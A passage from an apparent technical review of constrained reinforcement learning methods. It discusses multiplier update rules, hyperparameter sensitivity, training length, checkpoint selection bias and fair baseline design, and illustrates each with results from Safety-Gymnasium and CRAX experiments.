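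In this model, the swings never die out. In practice, they shrink if the policy has time to adapt to the current penalty before the penalty changes much. Proofs that these methods converge have therefore assumed that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. But if the multiplier changes slowly, many successive policies may break the limit before it takes full effect.

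### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues tested a wide range of multiplier learning rates on Safety Gym's four-legged robot, with four runs per setting. As in the simplified model, higher rates made the swings in cost smaller and shorter, and at high enough rates the swings disappeared. But the highest rates also lowered the return. On a button-pressing task, a rate of 0.1 made the penalty swing from one extreme to the other, which seems to have disrupted the agent's learning of the task.

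Their solution was to borrow a controller from engineering, called PID for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\ K_P(\hat C_k-d)+K_I I_k+K_D\max(0,\hat C_k-\hat C_{k-1})\big).$$

$I_k$ is the running total of cost minus the limit, with the total kept at or above zero. The $K_I$ term acts as the ordinary multiplier. The $K_P$ term responds to the current excess and vanishes as soon as cost falls to the limit, so it doesn't keep pushing cost down. In the simplified model, it acts like friction and makes the swings die out. The $K_D$ term raises the penalty while cost is climbing, even if cost is still below the limit.

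Adding the proportional term removed most of the swings over a wide range of $K_I$, while returns stayed fairly high. Tomilin and colleagues found a similar benefit in CRAX. Their PID agent exceeded the limit by less during training than the ordinary multiplier agent on every task where either exceeded it. The two agents finished with similar scores, so a table of final results would not show most of the difference.

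Zhang and colleagues also found that raising the multiplier learning rate could sharply reduce performance, especially in a method that uses a network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. They recommend setting it far below the policy learning rate. Stooke and colleagues agree that very high multiplier learning rates do harm, but in their experiments low rates produced the largest swings in cost.

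The two learning rates can't be compared directly to see which quantity changes faster in practice, because the size of the multiplier's step depends on the units of cost. Tomilin and colleagues use a multiplier learning rate of 3 but apply it to the excess cost per time step. The formula above uses cost per episode, so their rate is equivalent to 0.003 on Point Goal, which has 1,000-step episodes, and 0.015 on Reacher Reach, a robot-arm task with 200-step episodes. With the same setting, the multiplier therefore responds five times as fast to a given excess cost per episode on Reacher Reach.

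Stooke and colleagues show that multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on learning as dividing all the multiplier's settings by 10. So a published multiplier learning rate is hard to interpret without the reward scale and the units of cost.

Tomilin and colleagues also tried learning rates of 3, 10 and 30, with three seeds and 500 million steps per setting. On Point Goal and Point Push, a block-pushing task, final cost stayed within 0.5 of the limit of 25. On Reacher Reach, cost was 24.0, 22.3 and 28.3, while reward fell from 56.8 to 50.7 and then 40.6. Final cost therefore changed fairly little across a tenfold range of learning rates, though these figures don't show any swings earlier in training.

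### Which update rule is better

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) compares the ordinary multiplier, the PID version and a fixed multiplier. The researchers trained PPO agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks at two cost limits each, with ten seeds per setting. To choose the fixed multipliers, they first trained agents with 25 values between 0.1 and 10 on every task. The study took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

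No rule was consistently best, meaning that it had the highest return among the rules that met the cost limit. On seven of the eight tasks, at least one rule met each limit, and on six of those seven, the best rule changed with the limit. On the one-legged hopping task, for instance, the ordinary multiplier was best at a limit of 25 and the PID version at a limit of 400. An experiment that tests only one limit could therefore favor either rule, depending on the limit. Some of the changes in which rule was best may be due to chance, since results varied widely even with ten seeds.

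Spoor and colleagues kept the policy learning rate at 0.0003 throughout, so their results don't show how it affects incidents. The two adaptive multipliers also updated at different speeds. The ordinary multiplier had a learning rate of 0.035, while the PID version had an integral gain $K_I$ of 0.0001. By the paper's formulas, the integral part of the PID multiplier changes 350 times more slowly than the ordinary multiplier for the same excess cost. On the point robot's goal task with a cost limit of 10, training ended at a cost of 9.1 with the ordinary multiplier and 27.5 with the PID version. The smaller gain could explain much of that difference.

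The PID version's proportional gain was also only 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1. Even if the two papers scale cost differently, such a small gain probably provided little damping to test. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one PID configuration.

### The penalty weight changes the best learning rate

A penalty can also change how well a given policy learning rate works. In the parked-car example, adding a penalty of the same shape as the objective, with weight λ, makes the agent maximise $-(1+\lambda)(x-1)^2$. Each update then multiplies the error by $1-2\eta(1+\lambda)$. When λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.5, which reached the best distance in one update without the penalty, makes the agent alternate between 0.5 m and 1.5 m forever.

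Chen and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they trained PPO with a fixed multiplier on the car task. With a multiplier of 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0003 left cost above the limit, and 0.0006 worked better. The lower rate worked better with a multiplier of 5. An agent with a fixed multiplier is a penalty baseline, so the experiment suggests that the learning rate alone can determine whether such a baseline meets a cost limit. However, the experiment covered only two learning rates, with five runs at each.

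Their theoretical analysis explains the pattern. Let $L_R$ and $L_C$ be bounds on how quickly the gradients of reward and cost change as the weights move. The bound for the penalised objective is then $L(\lambda)=L_R+\lambda L_C$. Chen and colleagues derive two upper bounds on the error left after an update, and the learning rates that minimise them are

$$\eta=\frac{1}{2L(\lambda)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta=\frac{\mu}{2L(\lambda)^2},$$

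where μ is a lower bound on the objective's curvature. Both rates fall as the multiplier grows. The derivation assumes that the objective has the shape of a single bowl, which, as they acknowledge, is generally untrue in reinforcement learning.

Estimating *L* and μ takes a lot of computation, so the paper's practical method replaces the first formula with $\eta=H_1/(\lambda+H_2)$ and the second with a squared version. It sets $H_1=0.001$ and $H_2=3$, which gives a learning rate of 0.00033 when the multiplier λ is 0 and 0.000125 when it is 5.

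To test robustness, they scaled $H_1$ up and down by the same factors as the constant learning rates in the table above. Return became much less sensitive to the scaling, with its standard deviation across the eight settings falling from 41 to about 15. The standard deviation of cost fell only slightly, from 4.2 with constant rates to 4.0 and 3.4 with the two adaptive versions. Constant rates met the cost limit in five of the eight settings, and the adaptive versions met it in four and five. The adaptive rates made reward more predictable, but there is little sign that they did the same for incidents.

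Stooke and colleagues use a simpler correction, dividing the whole objective by $1+\lambda$. In the parked-car example, this exactly restores the original step. Without a correction like this, using the same learning rate for the constrained agent and the baseline can put one of them at a disadvantage, which is a reason to tune each with equal effort.

### The CRAX sweeps

Tomilin and colleagues took most of CRAX's settings from an existing code library, where they had been tuned for walking robots without constraints. They then varied one setting at a time on the easiest versions of three tasks, Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach. In Point Push, a robot pushes a block into goal areas and incurs cost when the robot itself touches a hazard. In Reacher Reach, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target and incurs cost whenever part of the arm is over a hazard. They ran each configuration with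 three seeds and 300 million steps.

The sweep covered four constrained methods with a cost limit of 25. One of them, P3O, multiplies its penalty weight by 1.1 when the agent exceeds the limit and by 0.9 otherwise. The table lists reward and then cost at each policy learning rate.

| Task | Method | 0.0001 | 0.0005 (default) | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | PPO with a multiplier | 10.1 / 24.7 | 25.3 / 24.6 | 51.4 / 25.1 |
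| Point Push | PPO with PID | 8.5 / 25.0 | 31.4 / 25.2 | 58.4 / 24.7 |
| Point Push | P3O | 20.9 / 25.8 | 34.0 / 25.3 | 60.2 / 25.3 |
| Point Push | FOCOPS | 49.8 / 24.6 | 50.3 / 24.2 | 47.7 / 24.9 |
| Reacher Reach | PPO with a multiplier | 20.7 / 23.8 | 38.0 / 25.6 | 82.3 / 24.4 |
| Reacher Reach | PPO with PID | 26.0 / 24.4 | 48.8 / 25.4 | 59.2 / 24.1 |
| Reacher Reach | P3O | 61.0 / 49.8 | 28.9 / 32.2 | 83.9 / 22.3 |
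| Reacher Reach | FOCOPS | 94.8 / 24.1 | 112.9 / 24.3 | 109.0 / 24.2 |

With the constraint unchanged, P3O's cost on Reacher Reach fell from 49.8 to 32.2 and then 22.3 as the learning rate rose, going from about twice the limit to just below it. If only one of these rates had been tested, P3O would have looked safe or unsafe depending on which one.

The exact figures are uncertain. In runs of 500 million steps, P3O at the default learning rate had a cost of 25.4 with three seeds and 24.6 with ten, so some of the excess at 300 million steps probably came from stopping training early. Tomilin and colleagues also warn that three seeds can make results on Reacher Reach and Point Push look too consistent, because the first three runs happened to agree more closely than later ones.

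For the other three methods, the learning rate barely changed cost, because their adjustable penalties bring cost close to the limit whether or not the agent is skilled. It did affect how much of the task the agent completed. On Point Push, PPO with a multiplier earned a reward of 10.1, 25.3 and 51.4 at the three rates, with cost always between 24.6 and 25.1. The three agents are equally safe by cost per episode, but if reward is a rough measure of blocks delivered, the agent with the lowest rate incurred about five times as much cost per block as the one with the highest.

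The learning rate also changed the ranking of the methods. On Point Push, FOCOPS earned the most reward at the two lower rates and the least at 0.001.

Lowering PPO's clip parameter, $\epsilon$, from 0.3 to 0.1 had an even larger effect. PPO divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and its objective gives no further credit for moving this ratio above $1+\epsilon$ or below $1-\epsilon$. A smaller $\epsilon$ therefore limits how far each round of updates changes behaviour. On Point Push, the change raised the reward of PPO with a multiplier from 25.3 to 81.2, of PPO with PID from 31.4 to 81.4, and of P3O from 34.0 to 82.1. Cost stayed between 24.9 and 25.9. FOCOPS, which has no clip, had a reward of 50.3, which was higher than all three before the change and more than 30 below them afterward.

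FOCOPS has its own coefficient for limiting policy changes, and lowering it raised the reward from 52.8 to 71.2 in a separate sweep of 500 million steps. Comparing each method at its best setting would therefore give a much smaller gap, even though the PPO-based agents trained for fewer steps. PPO did better both with a higher learning rate, which makes policy updates larger, and with a smaller clip, which restrains them, so the best combination would have been hard to guess without running the sweep.

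Some settings did change the cost of methods that usually kept it near the limit. The entropy coefficient sets a bonus for acting randomly, which encourages exploration. When Tomilin and colleagues removed the bonus on Reacher Reach, the cost of PPO with a multiplier rose from 25.6 to 32.0 and its reward fell from 38.0 to 11.8.

The safety-budget agent was the most sensitive. It uses a discount factor to track how much of its budget remains. On Point Goal, discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 gave costs of 99.8 and 93.6, close to plain PPO's. A factor of 0.999 brought cost down to 0.2, but reward fell to −0.6. The earlier finding that the safety budget hardly constrained the agent came from one setting and does not hold at 0.999, but none of the three settings gave an agent that was both safe and useful.

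The sweeps did not include plain PPO or the fixed-penalty agent, so they don't show how the learning rate affects a baseline's incidents. Neither baseline has a mechanism that brings cost back to a limit, so their costs may well vary more. With the default clip and 500 million steps, plain PPO reached a reward of 64.5 on Point Push, with a cost of 227.7. PPO with a multiplier and the smaller clip reached a reward of 81.2 in fewer steps, with a cost of 24.9. Plain PPO must therefore have been far from its best at the default settings. A better-trained version might cross more hazards while pushing more blocks, or it might take more direct routes and cross fewer.

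A better learning rate for the baseline could shrink the measured effect of a constraint, even if the constrained agent doesn't change. When a multiplier already holds the constrained agent near its limit, sweeping the baseline's learning rate matters most.

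## Training length and the choice of checkpoint

An agent's incident rate usually changes during training, with or without a safety constraint. A comparison can therefore mislead if one agent trained for longer, or if the researcher chose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from one moment in training) more favourably for one agent than for the other.

### Improvement without a constraint

Suppose a driving agent trains on reward alone. Because a collision ends the episode, the agent learns to avoid collisions as it learns to earn more reward. The agent collides in 16% of episodes at the start, and the rate halves every 2 million steps. After *n* million steps, the rate is

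$$p(n)=16\%\times 2^{-n/2},$$

which gives 4% at 4 million steps. A researcher keeps this agent as the baseline, adds a safety constraint to a copy of it, and fine-tunes the copy for 4 million more steps. The copy then collides in 1% of episodes, so the constraint seems to have removed three quarters of the collisions. But $p(8)$ is also 1%. The baseline would have reached the same rate with 4 million more steps of ordinary training, and the constraint contributed nothing.

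To find this out, the researcher has to continue training the baseline from the same checkpoint, for the same 4 million steps, with the constraint off. If fine-tuning resets the learning rate, the baseline needs the same reset. If the constrained copy had reached 0.5%, the constraint would have halved the rate from 1%, but a comparison with the old baseline would have shown a fall of seven eighths.

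A constraint can also change how quickly the collision rate falls. Suppose another constrained agent trains from scratch. It drives cautiously from the start and at first collides in only 8% of episodes, but it gets less practice in difficult traffic, so its collision rate halves only every 4 million steps.

| Million steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 16% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
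| Constrained | 8% | 5.7% | 4% | 2.8% | 2% |

After 2 million training steps, the constrained agent has 29% fewer collisions than the unconstrained agent. After 4 million steps the two have the same number, and after 8 million the constrained agent has twice as many. Each result is correct, but only for that length of training. Plotting both agents' collisions over the course of training shows this change, which is lost if only the final figure is reported.

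Learning curves also cross in real experiments. In Tomilin and colleagues' results, P3O earned more reward on average over the whole of training than both PPO with a multiplier and PPO with PID on five of the eight easiest CRAX tasks, but in the final results it was ahead of both on only four. So on at least one task, P3O led for part of training but finished behind.

A gap between two learning curves can also close without the curves crossing. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO with a multiplier on a speed-limit task for a four-legged robot, once in CRAX and once in Safety-Gymnasium with OmniSafe's code. Reward levelled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, but both agents ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around the limit. Stopping at 1 million steps would have made the CRAX implementation look better at the task.

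### 300 million steps against 500 million

Two hyperparameter sweeps in CRAX allow a rough comparison of training lengths. One ran for 300 million steps and the other for 500 million, and both included each method's default configuration. The figures below are for the easiest level of Reacher Reach, with three seeds per sweep and a cost limit of 25.

| Method | Reward, 300M | Cost, 300M | Reward, 500M | Cost, 500M |
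|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 38.0 | 25.6 | 56.8 | 24.0 |
| PPO with PID | 48.8 | 25.4 | 67.9 | 24.2 |
| P3O | 28.9 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 25.4 |
| FOCOPS | 112.9 | 24.3 | 120.7 | 24.1 |

Between 300 million and 500 million training steps, P3O's cost fell from 32.2 to 25.4 with no change in its settings. Three of the four methods were over the limit at 300 million steps, but only P3O was over it at 500 million, by 0.4. Comparing P3O at 500 million steps with a rival at 300 million could make the effect of extra training look like an advantage of P3O.

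These figures come from two separate sweeps, though, and three seeds are too few to measure the effect of training length precisely. With ten seeds and 500 million steps, P3O's reward on this task was 98.6, compared with 31.4 in the table. The choice of seeds therefore changed reward far more than the extra 200 million steps appear to have, and it may also explain part of the fall in cost.

A cleaner test would measure the same runs at both lengths. That works in CRAX because the policy learning rate stays constant, so a checkpoint at 300 million steps is the same policy that a run ending there would have produced. If the learning rate shrinks to zero by the end of training, a checkpoint from partway through a long run isn't the same as a finished short run.

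### Matching the training budget

Environment steps are the usual measure of training length. However, agents trained for the same number of steps may not have learned the same amount, because some algorithms learn from each step many more times than others. PPO discards each batch of experience after a few passes over it, while soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps past steps in a replay buffer and repeatedly samples from it at random.

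If an algorithm collects *N* new steps and then makes *G* gradient updates, each on a sample of *B* stored steps, the average number of times it uses each step is

$$\text{replay ratio}=\frac{G\times B}{N}.$$

Tomilin and colleagues controlled the replay ratio when they compared SAC with PPO. Their SAC agents collected 2,048 steps at a time and made 32 updates on samples of 1,024, which gives a ratio of 16. The buffer held only the latest million steps, because storing all 500 million was infeasible and the oldest would have come from very different policies. The PPO agents made six passes over each batch.

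| | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 500 million | 500 million |
| Average uses of each step | 6 | 16 |
| Samples processed | 3 billion | 8 billion |
| Time for one run on Reacher Reach | 13 minutes | 41 minutes |

No choice of settings makes all of these equal. If both algorithms had stopped after 13 minutes, SAC would have trained for only about 166 million steps. Cutting SAC's replay ratio to 6 would match PPO's use of data, but might put SAC at a disadvantage because it is designed to learn from old experience.

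To test a constraint, the researcher can compare PPO with PPO plus a multiplier, and SAC with SAC plus a multiplier, keeping steps and replay equal within each pair. PPO and SAC do not need equal budgets. Mixing the pairs can make the constraint appear to have an effect when it has none. On CRAX's low-ceiling task, for example, unconstrained SAC exceeded the cost limit while unconstrained PPO stayed under it. Comparing unconstrained SAC with constrained PPO would make it look as if the constraint had kept PPO under the limit.

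Two agents with the same settings can still make different numbers of gradient updates. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) proposes a multiplier with an extra correction that acts only while cost is over the limit. The method stops updating on a batch once the policy has moved too far from the one that collected it. Under such a rule, an agent makes fewer updates if its penalty pushes the policy to change quickly. Both agents should use the same rule, and the researcher should record how many updates each agent made. If the counts differ only because the constraint triggered the rule more often, the difference is part of the constraint's effect.

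Pre-training steps should also count towards the training total. In one CRAX experiment, agents trained with plain PPO on the hardest level of a task for half of their steps, then with a constraint for the other half. Tomilin and colleagues compared them with agents trained under the constraint for the same total number of steps. On Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit after this transfer. On a walking task with hazards along the path, transfer helped, because agents trained directly under the constraint had been so cautious that they stayed far below the limit. If only the constrained steps had counted towards the total, the transferred agents would have had twice as much training as the others.

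Pre-training sometimes produces a safety mechanism instead of a skilled agent. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) first train a backup policy that can steer a simulated vehicle back to a safe state. They then train the main policy together with a filter that allows only actions from which the backup policy can still recover. For a quadrotor drone flying a loop under a ceiling, the backup policy took 40 minutes to train and the main policy 12.75 hours. The backup training is part of the constraint, since an unconstrained baseline wouldn't use it, but readers still need to know how much training it took.

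Constraints usually add computing time as well. When Yun and colleagues added two walls to the ceiling, training the main policy with the same budget took 14.38 hours. Stopping a constrained agent and a baseline after equal hours would therefore give the constrained agent less practice. For a causal claim, it is better to match environment steps, the rules for updating, replay and any pre-training that teaches the task, and to report how long each agent took. Equal time suits a different question, such as which method to use when a computer is available for only one night.

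### Incidents during training and afterwards

Incidents during training and incidents under the finished policy are separate outcomes, and a constraint may reduce one but not the other. If a robot learns in a real warehouse, its training collisions matter too because they damage shelves, but if it learns in simulation, only the finished policy's collisions matter.

Tomilin and colleagues measure safety during training by cumulative violation. Let $C(t)$ be mean episode cost after *t* steps, *d* the cost limit, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ the start and end of training. Then

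$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt .$$

Cumulative violation is the average excess over the limit during training, as a fraction of the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and an agent has a cost of 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards. The excess is 50 for the first fifth and counts as zero after that, so cumulative violation is 0.2 × 50 / 25 = 0.4.

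Despite its name, cumulative violation is an average, not a total. If that agent trained for twice as long and kept its cost at 20, its cumulative violation would fall to 0.2, although it would have had more incidents in total. An agent whose cost stays at 24 scores zero, even though it has incidents throughout training. A count of all training incidents should therefore accompany the score.

On the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, in which a two-legged robot must stay under a speed limit, PPO with a multiplier, PPO with PID, P3O and FOCOPS all finished under the cost limit of 25, with costs between 3.1 and 19.3. Only FOCOPS stayed within the cost limit throughout training, and it barely learned to walk. P3O's cumulative violation was above 1, which means its average excess over the limit during training was more than 25.

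Tomilin and colleagues report cumulative violation only for these four constrained methods, so the scores do not directly show how much a constraint reduced incidents during training. On this task, though, plain PPO finished with a cost of 1,153, an excess of 45 times the limit, so it almost certainly had far more violations during training than any of the four.

P3O learned fastest of the four on average, but it had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks. A researcher who cares only about the finished policy might still choose it, but the violations during training could rule it out for someone who must train on a real robot.

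Belouadah and colleagues divide training into epochs, which are blocks of 20,000 steps in their experiments, and use two other measures. Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which mean episode cost is over the limit. They count only epochs after the first 30% of training. Writing *W* for that set of epochs and $C_k$ for the mean cost in epoch *k*,

$$\text{violation frequency}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{k\in W}\mathbf 1[C_k>d].$$

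Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until cost is back within the limit, averaged over violations and seeds.

Violation frequency and time to safety complement each other. The runs lasted 500 epochs, of which 350 count. Suppose agent A exceeds the limit in 35 non-consecutive epochs, and agent B exceeds it for 35 epochs in a row. Both have a violation frequency of 0.10, but A's time to safety is 1 epoch and B's is 35.

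Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long their own method took to recover on a humanoid running task. The agent took 2.3 epochs on average when small changes to the policy had little effect on cost, and 6.2 epochs (about 123,000 steps) when they had a large effect. The method is designed to make smaller corrections in the second case to avoid overshooting.

Neither violation frequency nor time to safety records how far cost exceeded the limit. Violation frequency also penalises agents that use their full allowance, because if an agent's expected cost is exactly at the limit, random variation will put about half of its epochs over. And it leaves out the first 30% of training, when unskilled agents may have many incidents. Time to safety cannot be measured for a violation that is still continuing when training stops, and leaving out such violations would make an agent that never recovered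 look safer than it was.

The cost of the last training episodes can be a poor guide to the finished policy's cost in tests. Ramanujam and colleagues compared the two for each method on their industrial planning problems and flagged any gap of more than 100 that was also more than 30%. On six of the eight problems in their main results, at least one method had a gap in cost that large, which is over four times the cost limit. Test results varied little between episodes on most of these problems, so noisy testing is unlikely to be the main reason. The gaps may arise because agents usually act partly at random during training but take their preferred action in tests. Papers should therefore state whether their costs come from training or test episodes, and use the same kind for both agents.

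### Selection bias

Training produces many checkpoints, and researchers often test several and report the best. This makes the result look better than it is, because the best score is partly luck.

Suppose an agent has 20 checkpoints, each of which collides in 2% of episodes. A researcher tests each one on 100 episodes. The chance that a given checkpoint has no collisions is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. The chance that at least one of the 20 has none is

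$$1-(1-0.98^{100})^{20}\approx 0.94 .$$

The researcher will therefore probably find a checkpoint with no collisions and report a rate of 0%, when its true rate is 2%. If the baseline agent also has a 2% rate, and the researcher tests only its final checkpoint, the constraint will appear to have eliminated collisions.

A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and testing it on another. On the new episodes, the chosen checkpoint would again collide about 2% of the time. The bias returns if the researcher chooses a different checkpoint after seeing the test results.

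Testing the chosen checkpoints on fresh episodes removes the luck in their scores, but the comparison is still unfair if the two agents' checkpoints were selected by different rules. Checkpoints can differ in their true incident rates, especially if a multiplier makes cost oscillate. A checkpoint picked from a low point in the oscillation may really be safer, and its incident rate will then be lower on fresh episodes too. The baseline's checkpoint should therefore be selected from as many candidates, with as many selection episodes and by the same criterion. If the researcher selects the baseline's checkpoint by reward and the constrained agent's by cost, the baseline's may be unusually risky and the constrained agent's unusually cautious.

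Testing the final checkpoint of every run avoids selection among checkpoints, provided that the researcher commits to this before seeing any results. But if an agent's behavior oscillates during training, its final checkpoint may be unusual. Belouadah and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over the last 100 epochs, a fifth of training. This average describes the training procedure well, but may not describe any policy that someone could use. For example, a mean cost of 24 could come from successive policies whose costs alternate between 10 and 38.

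### Whether ten episodes can rank checkpoints

Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds and tested it on 1,000 episodes per seed, or 10,000 episodes per method. Using ten seeds guards against judging a method by one lucky run, and 1,000 episodes give a fairly precise incident rate for each policy. But a large final test cannot make up for a poor choice of checkpoint, which could result if a researcher chose each checkpoint on only ten episodes to save time.

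| True incident rate per episode | Chance of no incident in 10 episodes | Expected incidents in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 1 |
| 1% | 90% | 10 |
| 2.2% | 80% | 22 |
| 4% | 66% | 40 |
| 16% | 17% | 160 |

Two of these rates match results in Yun and colleagues' experiments. In their lane-keeping task, a simulated vehicle follows a path designed to swing outside the lane, so an agent has to give up some accuracy to stay safe. An agent using a shielding method called MPS left the safe region in 2.2% of episodes, so ten episodes would usually have shown no failures. On the quadrotor task, an agent with a high fixed penalty was unsafe in about 0.1% of episodes, and ten episodes would almost never have included a failure.

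Ranking two checkpoints is harder still. If one collides in 4% of episodes and the other in 1%, and a researcher tests each on ten episodes, the safer checkpoint has fewer collisions 31% of the time. The two tie 63% of the time, usually with no collisions, and the more dangerous one has fewer the remaining 6% of the time. A researcher who breaks ties by reward may well pick the more dangerous checkpoint. With 1,000 episodes each, the expected counts are 40 and 10, and the safer checkpoint is almost certain to have fewer collisions.

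Ten episodes can still identify a policy that fails most of the time. They may also be enough when episodes are nearly identical, as in most of Ramanujam and colleagues' planning problems, where the final tests used ten episodes. Choosing a checkpoint by its rate of rare incidents takes many more. Just to have a 95% chance of seeing one collision from a policy that collides in 1% of episodes, the researcher must run about 300. If that is impractical, the researcher can select on a measure that varies in every episode, such as the closest approach to an obstacle, and save the collision count for the final test.

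In theory, the choice of checkpoint does not affect safety in Yun and colleagues' method, because the filter permits only safe actions whatever the main policy proposes. This guarantee requires an accurate model of the vehicle and a starting state from which the backup policy can recover. Under those conditions, the incident rate is zero from the first checkpoint, and further training improves how closely the vehicle follows its path. An unfiltered baseline has no such guarantee, so the measured difference in incidents can depend on how long the baseline trained and which baseline checkpoint the researcher tested.

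## Choosing baselines and tuning them fairly

A comparison can mislead if the researcher chooses the wrong baseline for the claim or tunes it less carefully than the constrained agent. This can happen even when both agents train for equally long and use the same rule for choosing checkpoints.

### Which baseline supports which claim

| Claim | Baseline that tests it |
|---|---|
| Information about cost reduces incidents | The same algorithm trained on reward alone (an unconstrained baseline) |
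| The constraint does more than a fixed penalty would | The same algorithm with the best constant penalty weight that a search can find (a tuned penalty baseline) |
| This constraint works better than other constraints | Another constrained method, built on the same algorithm if possible |
| The job needs a learned policy at all | A rule-based controller, meaning a program of hand-written rules, with the same sensors |

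The unconstrained baseline is the easiest to beat because it gets no information about cost. The CRAX results show how much the choice of baseline matters. Tomilin and colleagues counted a method as safe on a task if its mean episode cost was below 25 and reported the share of the eight tasks on which each method was safe.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
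| PPO, reward only | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Out of 24 combinations of task and level, PPO was safe only in the 3 where the limit isn't binding, while the penalty agent was safe in 12 and the multiplier agent in 23. In the other 21, the penalty agent was safe in 9 and the multiplier agent in 20. So a comparison with PPO alone would hide the fact that a plain penalty achieved nearly half of the multiplier's improvement.

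The remaining gap may also overstate what the multiplier adds, because the penalty baseline was untuned. Its weight was 1 on every task, and the hyperparameter sweeps left it out. With that weight, the penalty agent trains to maximise reward minus cost. In five of its 12 failures, its policy scored higher on that measure than the multiplier agent's policy did, which suggests that training worked and the weight was too low for a cost limit of 25.

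In the other seven, the multiplier agent scored higher. On the easiest level of Point Push, the penalty agent earned a reward of 26.9 at a cost of 150.8, for a score of −123.9. The multiplier agent earned 26.6 at a cost of 17.6, for a score of 9.0. A robot that stood still away from the hazards would have scored about 0. The penalty agent had failed at its own objective, so it may have needed better training settings as well as a different weight.

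In 5 of the 12 cases where the penalty agent met the limit, it earned more reward than the multiplier agent. In Point Circle, a robot earns reward for circling a fixed centre and incurs cost for leaving the arena or entering a hazard. At level 2 of this task, the penalty agent earned a reward of 82.8 with a cost of 9.3, while the multiplier agent earned 64.5 with a cost of 24.2.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a tuned penalty to be hard to beat. Suppose that a multiplier settles at λ*. From then on, the agent maximises

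$$J^R-\lambda^*(J^C-d)=\big(J^R-\lambda^*J^C\big)+\lambda^*d .$$

The last term is a constant, so this objective ranks policies in the same order as a fixed penalty with weight λ*. A multiplier can still be useful because it removes the need to search for λ* and adapts when the designer changes the limit. Its gradual rise may also help the agent learn the task before the penalty becomes strong. But to show that the multiplier leads to better policies, a researcher needs to compare it with a fixed penalty tuned for each task. Spoor and colleagues made this comparison with 25 weights per task and found no consistent winner.

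To show that a particular constraint helps, and not just having any constraint, a researcher needs to compare it with another constrained method. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) propose a constraint that gives the agent less credit for present and future reward whenever it breaks a limit. They added it to MPO, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Their baselines included MPO trained on reward alone and MPO with a PID multiplier. Because all three agents use the same algorithm, these comparisons separate the benefit of having any constraint from the benefit of this particular one. They also compared their agent with CPO, but a difference there is harder to interpret because CPO doesn't reuse old experience. A version of MPO with a tuned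 penalty would have been a useful additional baseline.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten constrained methods but no unconstrained one. Readers can use the results to rank SB-TRPO against those ten, but not to estimate how many incidents any of the methods prevented.

Sometimes an unconstrained baseline would be uninformative. Milosevic and colleagues also trained simulated human bodies, the largest with 90 muscles, to walk naturally. The reward favours low effort, and one of the constraints sets the target walking speed, so an agent without the constraints would do best by not walking. They instead used an earlier method for the same walking problem as the baseline.

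Comparing the learned agent with a rule-based controller shows whether the learned agent is worth having. For a delivery robot, the rules might be to drive toward the goal, slow down near obstacles and stop when one is within braking distance. If the rule-based robot collides as rarely as the constrained agent and completes as many deliveries, the simpler controller would be enough, even if the constraint reduced the learned agent's incidents. The thresholds in the rules need tuning too.

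Some run-time filters contain a controller that could serve as this baseline. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that switches to a pre-defined backup controller when the agent is about to leave a safe set of states. If the backup controller can attempt the task, running it alone shows how much the learned policy adds.

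### A complaint about unfair baselines

When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate studies of safe reinforcement learning using the original source code, they found three practices that gave the safe agents an advantage.

Some researchers restricted the starting conditions for the constrained agent only, so the baseline had to learn from a wider range of starts. A car that starts an episode at high speed just in front of a wall will hit it whatever it does. If a tenth of the baseline's episodes start this way and none of the constrained agent's do, the baseline will collide in at least 10% of its episodes. There can be a legitimate reason for the difference, since many safety filters only work from a safe starting state. The remedy is to give the baseline the same starts as the constrained agent.

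Another practice was to let the simulation continue after a crash, so that ordinary agents had to learn how to behave in a situation that no real vehicle could recover from. Hamilton and colleagues argue that a crash should end the episode, whereas exceeding a speed limit need not. (Continuing after a collision can also help an agent, as Wang and colleagues found, so the direction of this bias may vary.)

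Finally, researchers tuned the hyperparameters of the safe method and left those of the ordinary method at baseline values.

When Hamilton and colleagues accounted for these inconsistencies, almost all of the improvements that the original papers had credited to the safe methods disappeared. But they do not name the papers or tabulate the replications, so a reader can't check the claim or tell whether "almost all" refers to a handful of results or to dozens. The claim is therefore weak evidence about how common the problem is, though each practice is easy to look for in a new paper. In their own experiments, which trained 880 agents, Hamilton and colleagues required the baseline to have the same starting and ending conditions as the agents with filters.

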